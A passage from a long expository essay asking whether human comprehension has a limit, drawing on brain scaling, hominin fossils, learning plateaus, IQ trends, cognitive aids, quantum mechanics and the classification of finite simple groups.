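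The criticism is persuasive, partly because the old and new methods give similar counts of the minke whale's other brain cells, which are common enough to show up in small frames. But the new count comes from a single minke whale, and the new figure for pilot whales, about 3 billion, is a prediction.

Comparing species by neuron count also makes sense only if a neuron does the same amount of work in every species. Minke whale neurons have fewer of the spines that receive signals than giraffe neurons, and the whale neurons may use a lot of their energy to keep the brain warm. Researchers also have few tests of comprehension that a whale could take, so seeing little comprehension in whales is weaker evidence that they lack it than seeing little in chimpanzees would be for chimpanzees.

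Humans have about two and a half times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, a modest difference given how much more humans understand. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the proportions of an ordinary primate brain and stands out only for its total number of neurons. So if cortical neurons are roughly the right measure for comparing brains, comprehension must rise steeply with neuron count somewhere between chimpanzees and humans.

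### How hominin brains grew

Hominins are humans and the extinct species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) lists their average brain volumes, based on fossil skulls. For comparison, a chimpanzee's brain averages about 405 milliliters.

| Species | Average volume (milliliters) | Skulls |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (about 7 million years ago) | 360 to 370 | 1 |
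| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | 825 | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 1,227 | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Pleistocene | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 | more than 500 |

Most of the growth came late. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* reviews 193 fossils, in which brain volumes stayed below or slightly above 500 milliliters until about two million years ago. Bigger bodies don't explain this growth. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds that australopithecines had brains of about normal size for primates of their weight, and that brains began to grow much faster than bodies when *Homo* appeared.

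Researchers disagree about whether the growth was sudden or gradual. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases came with the arrival of a new species, and that brains grew independently in at least three lineages of *Homo*. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) applied statistical models to measurements from 285 skulls to separate changes within species from changes between them. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the more recent ones.

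Many hominins had brains between a chimpanzee's and a human's in size. The difference between the two living species looks like one big jump partly because the species in between are extinct. If *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* were still alive, we could test whether comprehension also rose gradually. We can't learn this from skulls, and stone tools provide only limited evidence. The first known stone tools, for example, appeared without any clear increase in brain size.

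The growth of hominin brains doesn't prove that evolution was selecting for bigger brains. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presents a mathematical model that reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. In the model, brains grow because brain size is genetically linked to the development of ovarian follicles, with no direct selection for brain size. The model could fit the fossils and still be the wrong explanation, but it shows that a long increase in brain size need not have been a trend toward greater comprehension.

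The trend has since stopped and may have reversed. In the table, average brain size falls by 11% between Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* and people today. DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023), in *Human brains have shrunk*, put the loss at 100 to 150 milliliters during the Holocene, which began about 11,700 years ago. In earlier work, DeSilva's group dated the decline to the last few thousand years and suggested that people in complex societies needed less brain tissue because they could rely on what others knew.

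Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalyzed the data from that earlier work and found no decline. Of the 987 skulls in the data, 578 were from the most recent century, while only 23 were from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago. When they gave each century one average value, human brain size looked stable over the last 300,000 years. DeSilva's group answers that this method gives a century with one odd skull as much weight as a century with hundreds, and that researchers have reported shrinkage in many parts of the world for nearly 90 years. The evidence that Pleistocene brains were larger on average seems fairly strong, but the evidence about when and why they shrank is much weaker. Human bodies also became smaller during the Holocene.

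The two sides agree that our species' brains have not grown in the last 300,000 years. People invented farming, writing and physics during that time, so human knowledge grew without bigger brains. Tattersall and colleagues argue that thinking in symbols, probably set off by language, gives better results with less brain tissue, which allowed brains to shrink. They can't check this directly, because skulls don't preserve the brain's wiring. If they are right, brain volume stopped being a good measure of comprehension just when comprehension started to grow fastest.

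### Why neurons make bigger brains expensive

Energy is the most obvious physical reason why brains don't keep growing. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of the calories burned at rest. If the body now uses 100 units of energy, doubling the brain's size at the same energy per gram would raise the total to 120, and the brain would use 40 of those, or a third. That isn't impossible, since newborns spend 65% of their resting energy on their brains, but newborns don't have to find their own food.

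Signal delay and wiring volume are harder to get around. Neurons send signals along thin fibers called axons, and signals in a bigger brain have farther to go. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but speed rises with only roughly the square root of width. Doubling an axon's width therefore makes its signals only about 40% faster, and it also doubles the axon's energy use.

If a brain doubled in length, width and height, its signals would have to travel twice as fast to arrive in the same time, so its axons would have to be four times as wide. Each axon would then have 16 times the cross-section and twice the length, so it would fill 32 times as much space. The brain's volume would be only 8 times as large, so the existing axons would take up four times their former share of it. The axons of the new neurons would need still more space.

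In real brains, axons don't thicken enough to make up for the longer distances, so signals take longer to cross a large brain, and most connections stay within local clusters of neurons. Mark Changizi, a neurobiologist quoted by Scientific American, thinks the many specialized areas in large brains are a way of coping with the wiring problem rather than a sign of intelligence. But long-distance connections seem to help with thinking. In brain-imaging studies, people with more direct links between distant areas had higher IQs and better working memory, although the working-memory study had only 29 participants.

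Smaller neurons would save space and shorten the distances, but they would also be noisier. A neuron fires when ion channels, which are tiny protein valves in its membrane, let charged particles through. Heat can open a channel at random. This hardly matters in a thick axon, which has many channels, but in an axon less than about 150 to 200 nanometers wide, a single random opening can set off a false signal. The brain's thinnest axons probably already send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist who helped calculate these figures, says that the cortex uses axons "pretty close to the physical limit."

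Even so, Laughlin doubts that brain function has a hard limit comparable to the speed of light. He expects diminishing returns, which would be a soft limit on brains rather than on comprehension. The same trade-offs would work against larger brains whether humans could already understand everything or almost nothing.

Another argument in the article is that evolution may have run out of improvements. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have brains that look very different, but the circuits they use for vision, smell and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Perhaps neurons can't be organized much better. This may be true of navigation, but it is little evidence about comprehension, because bees have the same basic arrangement as people and don't comprehend algebra. Something else must explain the difference, and evolution might not have run out of ways to improve it.

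### Minds made of something else

These trade-offs don't limit other kinds of mind in the same way. A fast nerve signal travels at about 100 meters a second and takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimeters wide. Light travels 450 kilometers in that time, so a machine that signaled with light could be far larger than a city and have delays no longer than a brain's. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so a data center that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

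Transistors, the switches in computer chips, also become unreliable when they are very small, and in 2011 Fox expected serious trouble at a width of about 10 nanometers. But engineers can start again with a different design, and they have since changed the shape of transistors to keep control of the current. Evolution has to modify the parts that animals already have, which the biologist Heinrich Reichert compares to building a battleship out of airplane parts.

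The limits of neurons are therefore no reason to think that humans have reached the greatest possible intelligence. They also don't show that a larger machine would comprehend anything new. A mind without these limits could have more memory and speed, which the optimists already accept.

### One jump and two readings

People draw opposite conclusions from the leap in intelligence that produced humans, and some see it as an exception. Echolocation and eyes seem to have evolved gradually, and it is hard to think of another animal that is vastly more intelligent than the species it evolved from. If humans are the only example, we have little reason to expect another such leap beyond human intelligence.

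But this comparison depends on treating chimpanzees as our ancestors. The brains of our actual ancestors passed through many intermediate sizes, perhaps as gradually as echolocation evolved. That growth stands out for its effect. Whether such an effect could happen again depends on whether brains crossed a threshold or, as the information-capacity theory holds, simply gained capacity.

If the change was gradual and so useful, it is also strange that it happened only once. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* describes the human brain as more or less a scaled-up primate brain, produced mainly by fetal growth rates continuing into infancy. It attributes this longer growth to changes in how a few genes are regulated, and concludes that the brain's structure isn't special enough to explain why no other lineage has matched it. Something else must have held the others back, perhaps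 the energy a large brain needs. That would make a second such change unlikely in wild animals, but it wouldn't show that greater comprehension is impossible.

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is probably finite because temperature, space, time and speed all are. He also questions the common assumption that its limit is far above humans, asking "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?"

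Whether space is finite is an open question, but even if Kelly is right that intelligence has a maximum, that doesn't tell us where the maximum is. The maximum speed, that of light, is more than 20 million times the speed of the fastest human sprinter. Kelly's question is a fair challenge to anyone who is sure that much greater minds are possible, but people who think humans are at the maximum have no better evidence.

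Kelly also argues that intelligence has many dimensions. Squirrels can remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do. On this view, it makes no sense to call a machine smarter than humans in general, or to say that humans have reached the maximum. Humans would have to be at the limit of every dimension that matters for comprehension, and human working memory, which holds only about four chunks, doesn't seem to be at its limit.

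On the other reading of the human case, the first species to build a civilization should be only about as intelligent as civilization requires, because evolution reaches lower levels of intelligence before higher ones and civilizations develop much faster than brains evolve. It would be a surprising coincidence if comprehension stopped increasing at that same level of intelligence.

Suppose there are n possible levels of comprehension, starting from the minimum needed for civilization. If nothing connects that minimum with the highest level any mind can reach, the highest is equally likely to be any of the n levels, so the chance that the two coincide is 1/n. But suppose there is a probability q that one ability, such as abstract reasoning, both makes civilization possible and lets a mind understand every subject, in which case the two do coincide. The overall chance that humans are at the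 top is then q + (1 − q)/n. With ten levels, it is 19% if q is 10% and 55% if q is 50%.

Neither number comes from data, but the formula shows whom the argument should persuade. It is strong against someone who thinks comprehension just happens to stop at the human level, but it has hardly any force against Deutsch or Ruthenis, who start with a high value of q. To persuade them, a critic would need a separate reason to doubt that one ability is enough to understand every subject, such as the case of the simulating chimpanzee.

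The timing of civilization also casts doubt on the premise that humans are only just intelligent enough for it. Human brains had reached roughly their present size by 300,000 years ago, but people began farming only around 12,000 years ago. They may have been capable of civilization for a long time and needed language, a suitable climate or more accumulated knowledge to start one. So humans could be well above the minimum intelligence it requires, though that wouldn't mean they are at the maximum.

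With only one case, we also know almost nothing about how often such jumps happen. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, and one lineage has built a civilization. If such jumps happen at random at a steady rate, one jump in 600 million years gives a 95% confidence interval for the average wait of about 110 million to 24 billion years. Even the longer figure may be too short, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where the jump has happened, however rare it is.

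The human brain is built on an ordinary primate plan and has only a few times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, yet humans can understand far more. This counts against the idea that comprehension always rises slowly and evenly with brain size. But it is little evidence that a second jump could follow from the human level, because we would see about the same large rise between chimpanzees and humans whether comprehension had reached its maximum or had much further to go.

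## What plateaus in human ability show

Tests of living people might show whether humans have reached a ceiling, while fossils and neuron counts can't. If comprehension has a limit, measured ability should stop rising somewhere, and it often does. But a plateau can have several causes. People may have reached a ceiling, but they may also have stopped trying or be using a method that can't take them any further. The test may have no harder questions left, or their ability may still be rising, but too slowly to notice.

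### Learning curves that flatten with practice

In *Skill and Working Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1982) describe a plateau that looked like a ceiling. They read random digits to a student, Steve Faloon, at one digit a second and asked him to repeat them in order. He managed seven on the first day and eight or nine over the next three. On the fourth day he said he had reached his limit, and most psychologists at the time would have agreed. On the fifth day he got past 10, and over two years and 264 sessions he worked up to 82.

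Faloon, a serious runner, had started to treat groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. To test whether this explained his progress, Chase and Ericsson gave him digits that couldn't be running times, and his span fell by about 20%. When every group could be a running time, it rose by more than 25%.

He got stuck again several times. Nautilus' *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, an extract from a book by Ericsson and Robert Pool, explains that at 22 digits he was remembering four groups of four and holding the last six digits by their sound. When he added a fifth group of four, he confused the order. He then tried four groups of four followed by four groups of three, which took him to 34 digits, where he plateaued again.

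Faloon's short-term memory doesn't seem to have improved. He almost always used groups of three or four digits, and his span for letters stayed the same. Chase and Ericsson concluded that short-term memory reliably holds three or four units however much a person practices. So he probably had a ceiling on short-term memory, but he got around it by storing the groups in long-term memory. Another participant turned digits into dates and times but never found a good way to store the order of the groups. She leveled off at about 18 digits and lost the motivation to continue after about 100 hours. If researchers had studied only her, they might have reported 18 digits as a ceiling.

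Pianists' finger speed can plateau in a similar way. *Surmounting the ceiling effect of motor expertise by novel sensory experience* (2025) describes an experiment by the neuroscientist Shinichi Furuya and colleagues, in which expert pianists practiced at home until they stopped getting faster. A robotic device then moved the fingers of one hand in complex patterns, faster than the pianists could on their own. Afterwards they played faster, even with the other hand. Slow complex movements and fast simple ones didn't help. In JST's *Brain plasticity opens the future* (2025), Furuya says the pianists' muscles were no stronger, so the change was probably in their brains.

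Both experiments show that we can infer little from a person being stuck, even an expert who is trying hard. Neither tested comprehension, though, since random digits have no meaning to understand.

Even without a change of method, improvement usually slows before it stops. In *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education*, Chinese students practicing musical pitches were correct 65.6% of the time on their first attempt at a pitch, 70.4% on their fifth and 72.7% on their thirtieth. Accuracy rose about five percentage points over the first four repetitions and about two over the next 25. Weaker students may have dropped out, which could account for some of the later gain.

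Switching to a new method can start a new period of improvement. Delaney, Reder and Staszewski (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, argue that the familiar curve, in which improvement slows with practice, describes practice with one strategy rather than practice at a whole task. Someone doing mental arithmetic, for example, might switch from working out an answer in steps to remembering it. But *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* points out that performance often gets worse while people try out a new method, and this drop could keep them on a plateau they are able to leave.

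Forgetting can also cause a plateau. Astral Codex Ten's *Skills Plateau Because Of Decay And Interference* suggests that experienced doctors stop improving partly because new knowledge fades or gets mixed up with old knowledge. If a student learns L facts a week and forgets a fraction f of what they know each week, their knowledge stops growing at L/f facts, where losses equal gains. A student who learns 10 facts a week and forgets 2% stops at 500. More years of the same study won't raise that limit, but reviewing old material well enough to halve the forgetting would raise it to 1,000.

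Relatively few plateaus seem to occur because people reach a test's maximum score, at least in one large dataset. *To learn or not to learn* examined 2,876 periods in which patients doing rehabilitation exercises at home didn't improve. The patient was regularly scoring near the top of the range for that exercise in only 9.7% of these periods. In the rest, patients may still have reached limits set by their injuries.

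### Reasoning that peaks while knowledge grows

Psychologists distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary. In tests of people of different ages, fluid scores tend to be highest in early adulthood, while vocabulary keeps growing into middle age or later.

Part of this early peak reflects differences between generations rather than decline with age. If each generation scores higher than the last, by about three IQ points a decade, a 70-year-old would score 15 points lower than a 20-year-old on the same test today without having declined. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* finds such gains between generations of older Europeans, though not for every ability. Following the same people for decades avoids this problem but creates others, because participants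 get used to the test and those in poor health tend to drop out.

Brains also slow down with age, so some of the decline is probably real. But comprehension can keep growing after fluid reasoning peaks. A physicist of 50 may solve a new kind of puzzle more slowly than at 25 and still understand far more physics. If fluid reasoning alone set the limit, people could hardly learn to understand anything new in their forties.

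Creative achievement is also hard to interpret. *Leveling Up Or Leveling Off* reports that famous composers are more likely to have written their best piece in their twenties than in their forties. Some may have lost ability or ambition, but others died before 40, including Schubert at 31 and Mozart at 35.

### The rise and fall of test scores

Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, according to *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*. This rise is called the Flynn effect. Over a century it comes to 30 points, so an average person from 1920 would score about 70 by 2020 standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. Most people in 1920 clearly weren't intellectually disabled, so the tests can't have been measuring the same thing throughout.

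In several countries the rise in intelligence test scores has since stopped or reversed. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) examines military test scores for Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to 1975 and fell for those born later. One theory was that less able parents were having more children, and that better schools and nutrition had been hiding the effect on scores.

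Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2019), in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, compared brothers to test whether genetic changes caused the rise and later fall in scores. Full brothers get their genes from the same parents, so there is no reason for younger brothers to have worse genes on average. Yet the rise, the turning point and the fall all appeared within families. The researchers had to allow for birth order and for missing scores, because men without scores tended to have low-scoring brothers. They conclude that changes in the environment caused both trends, but they don't know which changes.

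A biological ceiling is therefore a poor explanation for Norway's turning point. Men with much the same genes had scored higher a few years earlier, so the later men scored below a level that people like them could reach.

The scores may not show a change in general intelligence. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, analyzed the three parts of the Norwegian test, which the armed forces have kept unchanged since 1954. The rise, which lasted until 1993, came mainly from puzzles about patterns of shapes. The fall came from word comprehension and arithmetic. RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a summary by a company that makes IQ tests, gives two likely reasons for the fall: some of the words have gone out of use, and schools now teach less calculation by hand. Less practice at long division may lower people's scores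 without reducing their understanding of division.

American scores are similarly mixed. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber* reports that overall scores in one large study fell over 13 years. But The Debrief's *Reverse Flynn Effect* reports that spatial reasoning generally improved between 2011 and 2018. It also reports that the lead researcher, Elizabeth Dworak, said people might just be getting worse at taking such tests.

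Motivation probably matters too. Swedish men born in 1975 outscored those born in 1962 by 4.4 percentile points in logical reasoning. An article from CEPR, a network of economists, attributes part of this gain to economic incentives. People have more reason to develop a skill when employers pay well for it.

### Stages in childhood

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children's reasoning develops in stages. In the concrete stage, from about age seven, they understand that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't change the amount. In the formal stage, from about 11 or 12, they can reason about hypothetical cases and test one variable at a time. The number of relations a child can keep in mind grows on roughly the same timetable.

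Some of these plateaus come partly from the way adults ask the question. In a 1970s experiment, James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson showed young children two equal rows of counters. When an adult spread one row out, many children said it now had more counters. When a "naughty" teddy bear disturbed the row instead, far more said the rows were still equal. The children may have taken the adult's deliberate change as a hint that the answer had changed too.

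Children also don't seem to reach the formal stage automatically as they age. Conversable Economist (2019), an economics blog, discusses research in which fewer children reached the formal level, though more may have mastered the concrete one. If such a change can happen within a generation or two, schooling or daily life must affect how far children get.

Still, neither a better question nor a better teacher will get a three-year-old to understand algebra, though an ordinary teacher can often teach it to the same child ten years later. Of these four plateaus, this one gives the best evidence that a mind can be unready for an idea however well someone explains it. Time removes this plateau, so it isn't a ceiling as defined here. But it would become one if the child's mind stopped developing, as with Nagel's imaginary species, and adult brains have largely stopped growing. Children's brains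 mature while they learn, so researchers can't easily tell how much each process contributes to the change.

### Differences within the top 1%

If comprehension leveled off somewhere within the human range, extra ability might stop mattering near the top. In 1971, the psychologist Julian Stanley started the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which was planned to last 50 years. It had more than 6,000 participants in five groups when Lubinski, Webb and colleagues (2001) reported on it. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reviews its results.

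To avoid the problem of a test's maximum score, the researchers tested participants at 12 or 13 with the SAT, a college admissions test designed for students about four years older. Most participants had scored in the top few percent on ordinary school tests, which were too easy to tell them apart. *Psychological profiles of the mathematically talented* (Benbow and Lubinski, 1993) reports that, among students in the top 3%, SAT math scores predicted academic and career outcomes ten years later.

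The top 1% also covers a wide range of ability. On a standard IQ scale, it starts at about 135, and the top 1 in 10,000 starts at about 156. That 21-point gap is as large as the gap between an average person and someone in the top 8%. Lubinski, Webb and colleagues followed 320 people who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 for mathematical or verbal reasoning. They pursued doctorates at more than 50 times the usual rate.

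Gregory Park, Lubinski and Benbow made a more direct comparison in 2008. They tracked 1,586 people from the top 1% for more than 25 years and counted how many had earned a patent or published a scientific paper. Those with higher math scores at 13 were more likely to have done either, even among people with the same highest degree, so access to a doctorate can't be the whole explanation.

High math scores didn't guarantee any particular kind of success. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports that, after four decades, two groups of participants had 681 patents and 7,572 refereed articles between them, but only 4.1% of the participants had earned tenure at a major research university.

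These results are evidence against the idea that ability stops mattering above some modest level. They are weaker evidence about comprehension, because people earn patents and papers by being first, and slower people might have understood the same things later. The study therefore supports the claim that more able people comprehend more by any given date, but it doesn't show whether they could comprehend anything that the others never would.

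### Adults who never master algebra

Some adults never master algebra despite years of lessons. Deutsch would probably say they don't want to enough, and his critics would say they aren't able to.

Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* describes research by Ken Koedinger that seems to favor the optimists. His team analyzed 1.3 million interactions between students and educational software and found that students differed much more in what they already knew than in how fast they learned. A student in the bottom quarter for starting knowledge needed about 13 or more attempts at a typical skill to reach 80% accuracy, while one in the top quarter needed about four or fewer. When students were ranked by learning speed instead, the corresponding figures were eight and seven.

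But Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found that the second result depends heavily on which attempts researchers count. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated variation in learning speed more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the variation in starting knowledge hardly changed. The number of attempts also depends on how well a student is learning, since some programs move students on as soon as they have mastered a skill, and some students keep practicing without improving.

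Small differences in speed could also grow into large ones, because algebra builds on earlier mathematics. If a student needs 400 facts and procedures ready for use, but learns 6 a week and forgets 2% of what they know each week, they will level off at 300 however long the lessons continue. This looks like a ceiling, but cutting the forgetting to 1.5% a week would raise the plateau to 400. Years of failure with one style of teaching are therefore poor evidence that someone can't learn.

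Some people do have ceilings on what they can understand. Nobody expects a person with a severe intellectual disability to learn calculus, and Deutsch accepts that brain damage can have such effects. So not every human mind can be universal. Supporters of universality need to say where it begins, which is difficult because intelligence test scores have no obvious gap. If they think a person with an IQ of 100 is universal and a person with an IQ of 70 isn't, they should explain what changes in between.

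A smooth range of scores doesn't rule out a threshold. Water warms gradually but boils at a particular temperature, and computers vary smoothly in speed although they are all above Turing's threshold for universal computation. If universality has such a threshold, its supporters should be able to identify it by something other than test scores, but nobody has done so.

If an adult had language, curiosity and good teaching but could never understand algebra, they would be a real example of what Nagel only imagined. Such a case would make it more plausible that the most capable humans have a ceiling too, though it wouldn't prove it.

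### How to tell a plateau from a ceiling

*Plateaus and Asymptotes* separates plateaus, which people can leave, from asymptotes, which are real limits on performance. The best practical way to tell them apart is to change the method, teacher or tool and see whether performance starts improving again. In an example from Performance Science Digest, high jumpers went higher once they learned to go over the bar backward. Go players improved after 2016, when they could study the moves of stronger programs.

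If ability starts rising again after a plateau, the plateau wasn't a ceiling. If it doesn't, the strength of the evidence for a ceiling depends on how many different methods people have tried. Suppose each new method has a 30% chance of ending a plateau that isn't a ceiling. The chance that such a plateau persists after one method is 70%, but after ten independent methods it is only about 3%. Ten years of the same lessons count as one method. Even ten different methods might provide weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because the methods people invent may all share the same weakness.

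This rule is harder to apply to humanity as a whole. *Peak Intelligence* (2019), by the neurologist Steven Novella, predicts that science will meet a soft limit rather than a hard one, and says that nobody can tell during the slowdown how far along it is. If a subject stopped advancing, scientists could only keep trying different methods and tools, without knowing whether the right one existed.

The test also has to measure comprehension. A calculator would raise most people's arithmetic scores without helping them understand why long division works.

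## How writing, mathematics and collaboration extend comprehension

Many aids help people understand, though some, such as calculators, give answers without reasons. People owe most of what they understand, including all of physics, to tools and each other rather than to bigger brains. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Vlerick (2017) sorts these aids into other people, systems of thought such as logic and mathematics, and physical devices such as notebooks and telescopes. Each aid helps overcome a particular limit of the unaided mind.

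### What each aid does

Writing lets people store information outside their own memory. Multiplying 4,738 by 2,916 takes 16 single-digit multiplications, and very few people can remember all the results while they add them up. On paper, they only have to think about a few digits at a time.

Mathematical notation makes problems shorter to state. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote his algebra in words. One of his problems was to find a square that makes 39 when you add ten of its roots. In modern notation this is x² + 10x = 39. Adding 25 to both sides gives (x + 5)² = 64, so x + 5 = 8 and x = 3. The short version fits in working memory and makes the next step easier to see. A person can also work through the steps without thinking about squares, and return to the meaning at the end.

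Instruments turn signals that people can't sense into ones they can. Human eyes detect wavelengths between about 400 and 700 nanometers, so we can't see X-rays, but film records them as a visible image. Instruments supply evidence rather than explanations. Physicists could explain gravitational waves for about a century before a detector first recorded one in 2015.

Computers carry out calculations too long to do by hand. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used 1,200 hours of computer time to prove that any map can be colored with four colors so that neighboring countries always differ. Remmert and Waldecker explain in *Big mathematics* that critics found such proofs opaque because individual mathematicians might be unable to verify them in detail. A reader can understand why it is enough to check a long list of arrangements without understanding why every one of them passes. Boudry's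 essay in The Conversation gives a more extreme example from fiction. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a supercomputer works out that the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42, and nobody knows what that means.

Aids can also help people get past ideas they were born with. Vlerick cites experiments in which babies between three and eight months old looked longer at apparently impossible events, such as one object passing through another. Babies also seem to expect objects to move each other only by touching. Yet physicists came to accept that the Sun pulls on planets it never touches, and that solid objects are mostly empty space.

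Vlerick compares the mind's inborn biases to the habits of a chess player. The rules allow an enormous number of positions, but players rarely reach some of them because they follow guidelines such as protecting the queen. The comparison explains well how a bias differs from a limit, but it doesn't show that humans have only biases. Some arrangements of pieces can't occur in any legal game, such as one with a white pawn on White's own back row. The mysterians think that some truths are likewise impossible for humans to grasp.

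### Whether aids can be combined without end

Boudry and colleagues argue that people can combine these aids freely and keep inventing more. Ten aids allow 1,023 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million. They suggest that other animals may be like adding machines, which can do only a fixed set of tasks, while humans with their tools are more like universal computers. So, they argue, anyone who says that humans will never understand something, as McGinn says of consciousness, has to show that no combination of aids, including ones nobody has invented yet, would bring us any closer to understanding it.

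The number of ways people can combine their thinking aids is weaker evidence for unlimited comprehension than it seems. People can also combine the moves of a compass and straightedge endlessly, yet Wantzel proved that some angles cannot be divided into three equal parts this way. Archimedes knew that any angle can be if the straightedge has two marks on it, so a new kind of tool overcame a limit that no combination of the old ones could. The optimists' case therefore depends on people continuing to invent new kinds of aids, and neither side knows what those will be.

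McGinn has said that human intelligence will never solve the problem of consciousness. "Never" covers every future tool, so it is fair to ask him to rule them all out. Taken literally, that demand is impossible to meet, because nobody can examine tools that don't exist. Even if humans really were closed to some subject, the mysterians could not prove it this way.

Optimists are also making a prediction about future tools when they call a hard limit unlikely. A critic could equally ask them to show that some combination of aids will make every subject comprehensible. Boudry and colleagues don't claim this, and they accept that people may never fully comprehend some theories. In The Conversation, Boudry calls it arrogant to presume that some things we haven't thought to ask about will stay unknown forever, but it would be just as rash to presume that none will. A more reasonable rule is to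 require more evidence for more confident claims, so a mysterian who says only that a ceiling is fairly likely has much less to prove than McGinn.

A mysterian could also try to meet the demand without considering every device, because a human mind still has to understand whatever an aid produces. X-ray film helps because people can see shadows, and a written proof helps only if its readers can follow the steps. If people couldn't understand an idea in any form, better devices wouldn't help. But a mysterian would have to describe what people can understand as exactly as Wantzel described the permitted moves. The best candidate so far for a limit is the small capacity of working memory, and chunking gets around it whenever an idea has parts that make sense by themselves.

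### What physicists understand about quantum mechanics

Boudry and colleagues use quantum mechanics as a test case for how far aids such as mathematics can extend comprehension. The theory is accurate, but the physicist Richard Feynman said, "I think I can safely say that nobody understands quantum mechanics."

A simple experiment shows why. A particle of light can reach a detector by two paths. If we block either path, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. With both open, it may arrive every time or never, depending on the exact lengths of the paths, although we would expect it to arrive half the time.

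Physicists predict this by giving each path a number called an amplitude. They add the amplitudes and square the size of the total to get the probability. Here each amplitude is ½ in size, so one path alone gives a probability of (½)² = ¼. If both amplitudes are positive, they add up to 1, and the particle always arrives. If one is positive and the other negative, they add up to 0, so opening the second path stops the particle from arriving. Amplitudes are generally complex numbers, which allows for every probability in between.

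The calculation is easy, but it is hard to say what an amplitude is. It can't be the chance that the particle takes a particular path, because chances are never negative. Physicists haven't settled on one mathematical description of a quantum state. Most describe it as a vector, a kind of arrow in an abstract space. A few use Wigner functions, which resemble ordinary probabilities except that some of their values are negative. Both descriptions give the same predictions.

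Metaphors have made quantum mechanics less strange. When the peak of one water wave meets the trough of another, the water stays level, and quantum amplitudes of opposite sign cancel in the same way. The wave metaphor also explains most of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a particle can't have both an exact position and an exact momentum. To make a short pulse from any kind of wave, you have to mix many wavelengths. If Δx is the spread of the pulse in space and Δk the spread in its wavenumber (2π divided by the wavelength), then Δx·Δk is always at least ½. Quantum mechanics adds only that a particle's momentum p equals ħk, where ħ is a very small constant. Multiplying by ħ gives Heisenberg's formula, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2.

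People can also build one metaphor on another. Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a mountaintop so fast that it never lands. Once people were familiar with planetary orbits, Ernest Rutherford could describe an atom as a tiny solar system. Teachers still start with that model, then show students where it fails and replace it with a better one.

The wave metaphor eventually fails too. The wave that describes two particles spreads through six dimensions rather than three, so nobody can picture it as a ripple on a pond. Physicists then have to rely on the mathematics, but Boudry and colleagues say that physicists gradually get a feel for that as well. A beginner has to calculate carefully to get even a trivial result, whereas an expert often knows what sort of answer to expect before starting and senses when a conclusion is wrong.

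That roughly meets de Regt and Dieks's test of intelligibility, so by their standard Feynman was too pessimistic. But physicists still disagree about whether the wave is real or only a summary of what an observer should expect to see. Someone can have an excellent feel for the results without knowing which is true.

Boudry and colleagues think this gap may narrow further, because people once found it just as absurd that the Earth moves or that invisible organisms can kill a person. Some of that change is probably just familiarity. Most people now accept that the Earth moves, but many would struggle to explain why they don't feel it. If the same happens with quantum mechanics, physicists might stop being puzzled by it before they understand it any better.

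### The longest proof in mathematics

Collaboration can produce an explanation too long for anyone to master alone, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, for example the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. According to the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

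Most of the work went into proving that the list is complete. In 1972 the mathematician Daniel Gorenstein proposed assuming that some finite simple groups were missing from the list and studying the smallest of them. He divided the possibilities for this group into cases, so that mathematicians could take one case each and show that it contained no new group. Remmert and Waldecker say people at the time thought the plan was good but completely unrealistic. Within about ten years, mathematicians agreed that the proof was finished.

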